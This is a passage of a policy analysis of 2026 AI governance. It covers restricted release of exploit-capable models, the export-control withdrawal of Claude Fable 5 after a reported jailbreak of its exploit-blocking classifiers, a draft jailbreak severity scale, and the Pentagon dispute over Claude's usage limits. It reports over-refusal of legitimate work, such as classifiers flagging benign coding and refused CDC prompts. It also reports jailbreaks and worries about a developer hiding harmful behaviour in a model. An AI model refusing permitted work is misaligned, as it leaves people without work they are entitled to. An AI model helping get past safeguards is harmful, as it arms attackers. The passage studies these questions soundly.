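The evidence on attacks across all software is mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), found that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in earlier years. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

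Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported more worrying figures from Google, which show that the number of exploitations has almost doubled. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. A general rise in attacks is compatible with Mosk's result, which concerns newly published flaws in 13 firms' products, but it means that a government shouldn't treat that result as evidence that software in general became safer.

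Lbath and colleagues found that the time before CISA lists a flaw as exploited has not shortened. The median has been two to five days every year since 2022. They suggest the overall pattern may arise because defenders have absorbed the extra flaws or because attackers are not yet using AI at scale. Public records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

If the second explanation is correct, the calm is temporary. *CyberBinGym* (2026) describes how experts traditionally took days or weeks to work out an attack from a patch. AI can now sometimes do it much faster. Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

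GLM-5.3 came out in August. In Anthropic's comparison, it built complete exploits in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mosk's one-month results cover flaws published up to August, and the three-month results stop in May or June. The study therefore mostly describes a period when attackers had nothing as good as the partners' model. The same analysis of flaws published since September would be a harder test.

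### What a government can learn from this

The strongest lesson is that companies that own widely used code should have the model, because they can use it to publish more repairs without necessarily taking longer to make them. Lbath and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wider records. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software in 2026 as a year earlier, while third parties published 1.6 times as many.

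The study does not compare restricted release with open release, so it cannot show whether keeping the model from everyone else helped. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in April, the partners would still have had it and might have found just as many flaws. Independent researchers, smaller vendors and criminals would also have had it. Attackers lacked the model throughout Mosk's main comparison, whichever firm's products they attacked, so the difference between the groups does not show what attackers would have done with it. Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect on misuse from the identity checks that developers use to control access.

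The results suggest that very short restrictions achieve little of this benefit. The partners' gains built up over months, and vendors take more than three months to fix the flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reports. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, for example, left its customers little time to repair anything. Very long restrictions are also of limited use, because open-weight models catch up. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting a frontier model delays the spread of its abilities by only months.

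Mosk points out that excluding Chinese and Russian firms from a restricted release leaves more undiscovered flaws in their software. People in other countries use that software too, and criminals assemble networks of hijacked routers to attack other targets. An American hospital could be attacked through Chinese routers that nobody had searched for flaws with the better model.

A government could get better evidence from the next restricted release. When more organisations qualify than a developer can admit at once, the developer could admit them in random order. Those waiting would be a fair comparison group, and they would wait no longer on average than under any other order. The developer should give some organisations extra credits for an older model instead of access to the new one, to separate the effect of the new model from that of the money. Officials would need to record how quickly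 customers installed the patches and how often attackers broke in, because public lists of flaws do not show either. The experiment would measure only the benefit to defenders. To estimate what attackers would do with open access, officials would have to study what happens after an equally capable model becomes available to everyone.

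## Withdrawing a released model: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export controls

Restricting a model that is already on general sale means taking it away from people who use it. The US government did this to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, in what Greenberg Traurig described as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Three letters in eighteen days

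Anthropic released both models on 9 June. The next day it published proposals to give governments the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Around that time, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From that moment, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign person use it, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. The company faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Axios. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

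On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could check the organisations on the list but not Fable 5's millions of users.

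A third letter, on 30 June, told Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. The letter expressly covered foreign employees, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before it was withdrawn, returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

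### What each side said

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The official said the administration asked Anthropic to pause the new models and sent the letter when that failed. Bove cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner".

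The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A better classifier can stop a jailbreak, but it wouldn't protect weak government systems from an attacker with a similar model. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote of two weeks of work with Anthropic on Fable 5's "alignment", so outsiders can't tell whether stronger government defences had been a condition for lifting them.

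In its first account, on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a similar weakness, developers could hardly release anything.

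On 30 June Anthropic gave more detail. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code on 12 June, a significant omission because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block requests to write exploits.

Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

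These accounts are mostly compatible. Officials apparently asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Anthropic declined because it thought the finding was harmless. The two sides mainly disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure that.

### How serious was the bypass?

The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence for Anthropic's side. If anyone abroad could find the same flaws with Kimi K2.7, blocking foreign access to Fable 5 would not have protected the flawed software.

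But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and only on the flaws in Amazon's report. Its results show that those flaws were easy to find, but not what the same method would have produced on harder code. To learn that, testers would have to use the method on software where Mythos 5 finds flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic said the method exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but it did not describe such a test.

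Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is right, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act. But CAISI may not have reached that view until after 12 June, and the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

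Several outside experts thought the government had overreacted. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cited Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who had reviewed parts of the Amazon report, to support the view that the behaviour was nothing special. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, took CAISI's reported approval to mean that the intervention had been unnecessary. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in outside tests of models on sale in July, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

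CNAS considered the severity unresolved. It noted that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, more independent work within days. It also noted that in April UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. The government put no export controls on GPT-5.5, so it was evidently not applying a general rule about jailbreaks.

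A reasonable argument for treating Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5 is that its underlying model is much better at writing exploits, so a complete bypass would do more harm. This justifies close attention to any report about Fable 5, but it doesn't justify treating a narrow bypass as a complete one.

Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Trump's advisers had publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Within two weeks the White House had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic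 received an order after launch.

Kahn also quoted Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon until the government believed it. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models like Mythos were dangerous in the wrong hands, so the officials' alarm is understandable. But they still needed to find out whether Amazon's method gave anyone dangerous abilities.

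### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. Most controls appear in public lists of goods and technologies. BIS can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The government has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

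A private letter lets the government restrict exports quickly without warning the foreign buyer. For Fable 5, the speed was useful, but keeping the letter private made little sense because millions of customers noticed the withdrawal at once. They had to rely on Anthropic's description of the order until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services. But it found no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreign person,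 including Canadians and Britons.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law covers more than shipments. If a company in Seattle shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to Canada. This deemed-export rule applies when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, which here means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident.

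Now suppose the same engineer sends a program to Fable 5 and gets back a repaired version. The engineer has received code but has not seen the model's weights, architecture or source code. The June order treated this exchange like the disclosure of the chip design.

BIS's own published views, however, mostly suggest that remote access is not an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that a customer's remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In June Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that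 power, though Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

The government could reply that a user can learn a great deal about a model by questioning it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, giving access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

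Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which is translated from the source code programmers write. A skilled person can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

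Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised another theory, that a single answer might count as technology if it helped someone make a controlled item, because the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under this theory, an exploit could perhaps count as an export but a redrafted contract could not. The June order covered both because it applied to the models as a whole.

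The government's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom it exempted first. They may work directly with the weights, and giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. But the law is unsettled even on that point. The Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

### Free speech and the route to court

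The regulations' exemption for published software partly protects free access to information. Harvard Law Review described the exemption as a plausible defence for Anthropic, since the company had put Fable 5 on general sale. But to use it, Anthropic would have to show that it had published the model, which fits awkwardly with its other argument that access is not an export because customers never receive the model. A lawyer can argue both in the alternative, though a judge may accept only one.

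A second free-speech argument comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions. That law bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. To rule against the controls on free-speech grounds, a court would therefore have to apply the emergency law anyway or rely directly on the First Amendment.

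Companies have few ways to challenge such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The export regulations let a company appeal to Kessler, but his boss, Lutnick, signed the letter. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company that sues has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

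One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States in Washington on 23 June to undo the order. It is an American company with employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond both statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also raised the argument about informational materials.

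Fable 5 became available again eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before any ruling, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Courts rarely decide a case of this size in eight days, so a government can use a doubtful power for a few weeks and withdraw the order before a judge rules on it. The Commerce Department could still make the same legal argument about another model.

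### Scoring the jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the method. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

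The table applies the draft to the Amazon report. The scores are estimates from the public evidence.

| Measure | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but exploit code for only one | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | The method needed little skill, but the output was far from a complete attack | Medium |
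| Discoverability | Amazon had it within two days of launch, but reported it privately | Disputable |

On Anthropic's evidence, the first row is enough to rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The last row shows a problem with the draft. It gives full marks for discoverability to a method so easy that it "might as well be public" and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but Amazon's method seems to have been both.

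The result also depends heavily on the score for capability gain. Suppose an official thought the exploit code would help a beginner a little and scored it 1. With 1 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponisation and 3 for discoverability, the total would be 7. If every measure runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, that is 7 out of 16, probably in the middle of the scale. A one-point disagreement over capability gain would therefore decide whether the finding was treated as a curiosity or as something that needs a response.

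Someone therefore has to decide which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers greatly. The same answer would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A developer threatened with a recall has a reason to search for a weaker model that matches its own, so CAISI or another outside body should make the comparison.

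CNAS proposed a different set of measures, in which "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion" resemble Anthropic's. It also adds "depth", which measures whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This addition is useful because an attacker gains more from a model that can complete a 32-step intrusion than from one that answers a single question.

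Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that a jailbreak score could mislead officials in the same way as CVSS scores, which rate security flaws without accounting for whether anyone is attacking them or what the affected computer does. Federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for years, until CISA replaced them with a method that takes such facts into account. Similarly, tricking a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than tricking a model that controls a company's servers, even if the method is identical.

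Resilient Cyber also proposed that an organization independent of the developers, such as OWASP, maintain the scale. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security standards and is drafting a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project.

The scale has since moved to a wider industry group. In November the Frontier Model Forum, founded by the large AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would spare officials from comparing one company's "severe" with another's "moderate". But developers still control the scale, and it will not prevent another dispute like June's unless the government also agrees to use it.

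### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but too little to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber said CAISI had verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic said only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and thought them very strong.

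Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. When a Resilient Cyber writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, a classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8.

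Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. It prohibits some tasks outright, such as writing ransomware. In Fable 5 it also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, which professionals do legitimately but criminals do too. It expects to allow many "low-risk" tasks, including finding flaws that other models can find, and it doesn't intend to block "benign" ones such as debugging. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the new classifier mostly blocks low-risk and benign work, much of which should be allowed by the company's own standards. Stamos warned that such restrictions would push security companies towards Chinese models.

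Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
- **Information.** It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and let them see its threat reports before publication. It will also join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
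- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and supply a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had been giving its models to CAISI for testing for almost two years. The promises of computing power, staff and advance reports went further. They could make the next review better informed, because testers would see new safeguards along with the model. But Anthropic made these promises while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would freely agree to. Anthropic wanted the rules written into law and applied equally to its competitors.

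Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Researchers can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, may tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel excludes jailbreaks in other fields, such as biology. Most developers exclude all jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, so a researcher who finds one in another company's model may have nobody to tell except the government or the press.

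### What a workable recall needs

CNAS recommends a standing process at CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, repeat the attack, try it on other companies' models and rate the danger. In June the government issued an order about a day after Amazon's call. Running a handful of tasks on eight existing models should not take long, and officials would have known from the results whether they were dealing with an emergency.

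If criminals were already using a universal jailbreak against power grids, a government could issue a temporary order that would expire after a few days unless testers confirmed the danger. Anthropic says it would begin deploying emergency safeguards as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of that severity, and it has created a team to watch for reports around the clock.

The order should also be no broader than the problem requires. CNAS lists several steps short of a shutdown, such as patching the jailbreak, strengthening the overall safeguards or limiting access to users with verified identities. Anthropic can adjust how cautious Fable 5's classifiers are, so officials could have asked it to send all security work to Opus 4.8 while they investigated. People using Fable 5 for other work, such as lawyers and novelists, would then have kept their access.

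Barring foreigners was a poor fit for the risk, because an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the rule would have let the American keep using Fable 5. Before signing an order, officials need to ask the developer and the cloud platforms what they can switch off, for whom and how quickly. If they had asked, they would have learned that this order meant a worldwide shutdown.

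Customers need a substitute when a model is withdrawn. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call the withdrawn models, including software that automatically switches to the newest one, and reroute them to another model. It also told companies to record when they lost access and what they used instead, and to check that the replacement met their legal and contractual duties. A hospital can't do all this on a Friday night, but a developer can help by keeping an older model available, as Anthropic did, and customers can test that model before they need it.

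The government should state in writing what would end the recall. In June officials mentioned both a jailbreak and weak government systems, and Anthropic could fix only the first. Just Security urged the department to explain publicly what the threat was, what steps would remove it and whether it might treat other models the same way. Mayer Brown suggested a more formal solution, in which BIS would put dangerous models in an existing category for newly controlled technologies and publish the technical threshold. Every developer would then know the rule, but BIS would still need a sound legal basis for treating access as an export.

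Even a well-designed recall works only on models that somebody can switch off. It can't recover exploits that users have already obtained, and it doesn't affect competing models. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone with Kimi K2.7 could still find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

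## Agreeing terms for military and government use

A defence ministry that buys a frontier model has to agree with the developer on how its staff may use the model. The contract can allow any lawful use, which leaves the ministry to decide what the law permits, or it can rule out particular uses that the law might allow. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic, which already supplied the Pentagon, wanted to keep two exclusions. The lawsuits that followed made public many of the two sides' emails and technical arrangements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them in the most detail.

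### How a limit works after delivery

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to stop a banned use. If an official had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak, and could then have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

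A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even when the company isn't monitoring the model's use. But models refuse legitimate requests too. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during an air-defence operation could lead to deaths. A model may also fail to refuse a banned use, because when it is asked to match names with addresses, it may not detect that the task is part of surveillance.

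Another option is to have the developer's staff approve exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed this in December 2025, and that officials would have had to call the company in real time. Staff can judge an unusual case better than a fixed rule can, but a commander under attack cannot wait for the company's approval.

Finally, a developer can withhold new versions. This is a slow form of pressure because the delivered model keeps working. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It could change the model only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before the Pentagon decided whether to install it. A developer could in theory hide a harmful behaviour in the replacement, and tests can miss behaviour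 that appears only in rare situations.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The two exclusions were in force throughout, and the Pentagon recorded no concern about supply-chain risk.

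In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the last two. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

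Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an analyst may be allowed to read any one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and build a profile of each person.

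Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

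Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 2 March, the next working day, Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

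### What the designation forbids

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives agencies a similar power. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with intelligence agencies.

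The laws exclude a company's products from certain government work. Under Section 3252, a contractor building a targeting system for the Pentagon could not put Claude in it, but could still use Claude in an unrelated product for hospitals. A cloud firm could not supply Claude for the covered military systems, but could keep selling it to everyone else. The rules for that section also exempt equipment a contractor buys only incidentally to a contract.

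Hegseth's social-media order went much further. Read literally, it would have made Amazon choose between selling cloud services to the Pentagon and selling Claude to any customer. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

Contractors had to react before they knew which version would stand. In a memorandum of 5 March, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

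Even the narrower ban can lead a company to drop Claude altogether, because keeping it out of defence work means tracking which employees and tools use it. After the Pentagon won in court in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Claude entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Two courts reach opposite results

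Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other measures before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

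| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk defined as | An adversary may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Designation struck down | Exclusion in force, rehearing requested |

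Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, which might have cleared up a basic error. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government offered no evidence that the company had a way to do so. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

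The decision also broke the procedure that Section 3252 and its regulations require. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures the department had considered, but he did not. The department's under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while negotiating with the company. Lin rejected only Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers and its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

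In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the exclusion was lawful. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges disagreed about whether "manipulate" in the statute requires bad intent. The majority read it as only arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, so Anthropic's openly stated restrictions could count as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant subversive acts by deception.

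The difference in wording explains part of the split between the courts, since "subvert" suggests hostility more strongly than "manipulate", but it does not explain why only one court found retaliation.

Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply for being willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Software licences often restrict what customers may do, so this reading could reach many suppliers that have never deceived anyone. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

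On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

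### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the department, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei was criticising a competitor that had just won business from Anthropic, but his memo still raises the question of where a limit should be placed.

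A safety layer is a set of technical controls around the model. With one in place, a developer can accept "any lawful use" in the contract and still supply a system that refuses some requests. The controls can stop a banned use as it happens, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. But they are effective only if the customer leaves them on and the developer can tell whether they are working. They may also refuse requests unexpectedly, so a commander might prefer Anthropic's contractual limits, which could not interrupt an operation.

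In spring 2026 the Pentagon also announced agreements to run other developers' models on its classified networks. Under Hegseth's January order, any company signing a new AI contract, including Google, must accept the lawful-use clause. If these models run as Claude Gov did, their developers will not see the prompts either. Keeping any promise about surveillance would then depend mainly on the Pentagon's own lawyers and inspectors.

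Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, acting in their personal capacities. Former military leaders and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic in separate briefs.

### Should a vendor be able to say no?

Trump and Hegseth argued that the elected commander-in-chief should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, which is a strong reason for a government to refuse a contract that gives a company a say in operations. It is a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic, because its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using another model for the same task.

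The argument would be stronger if every leading developer refused the same use, because a few executives could then in effect set military policy. Congress could respond by passing a law on when the government may require developers to supply their models, which would at least settle the question in public rather than in contract negotiations.

Supporters of the designation also argue that a restricted model is a military risk. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

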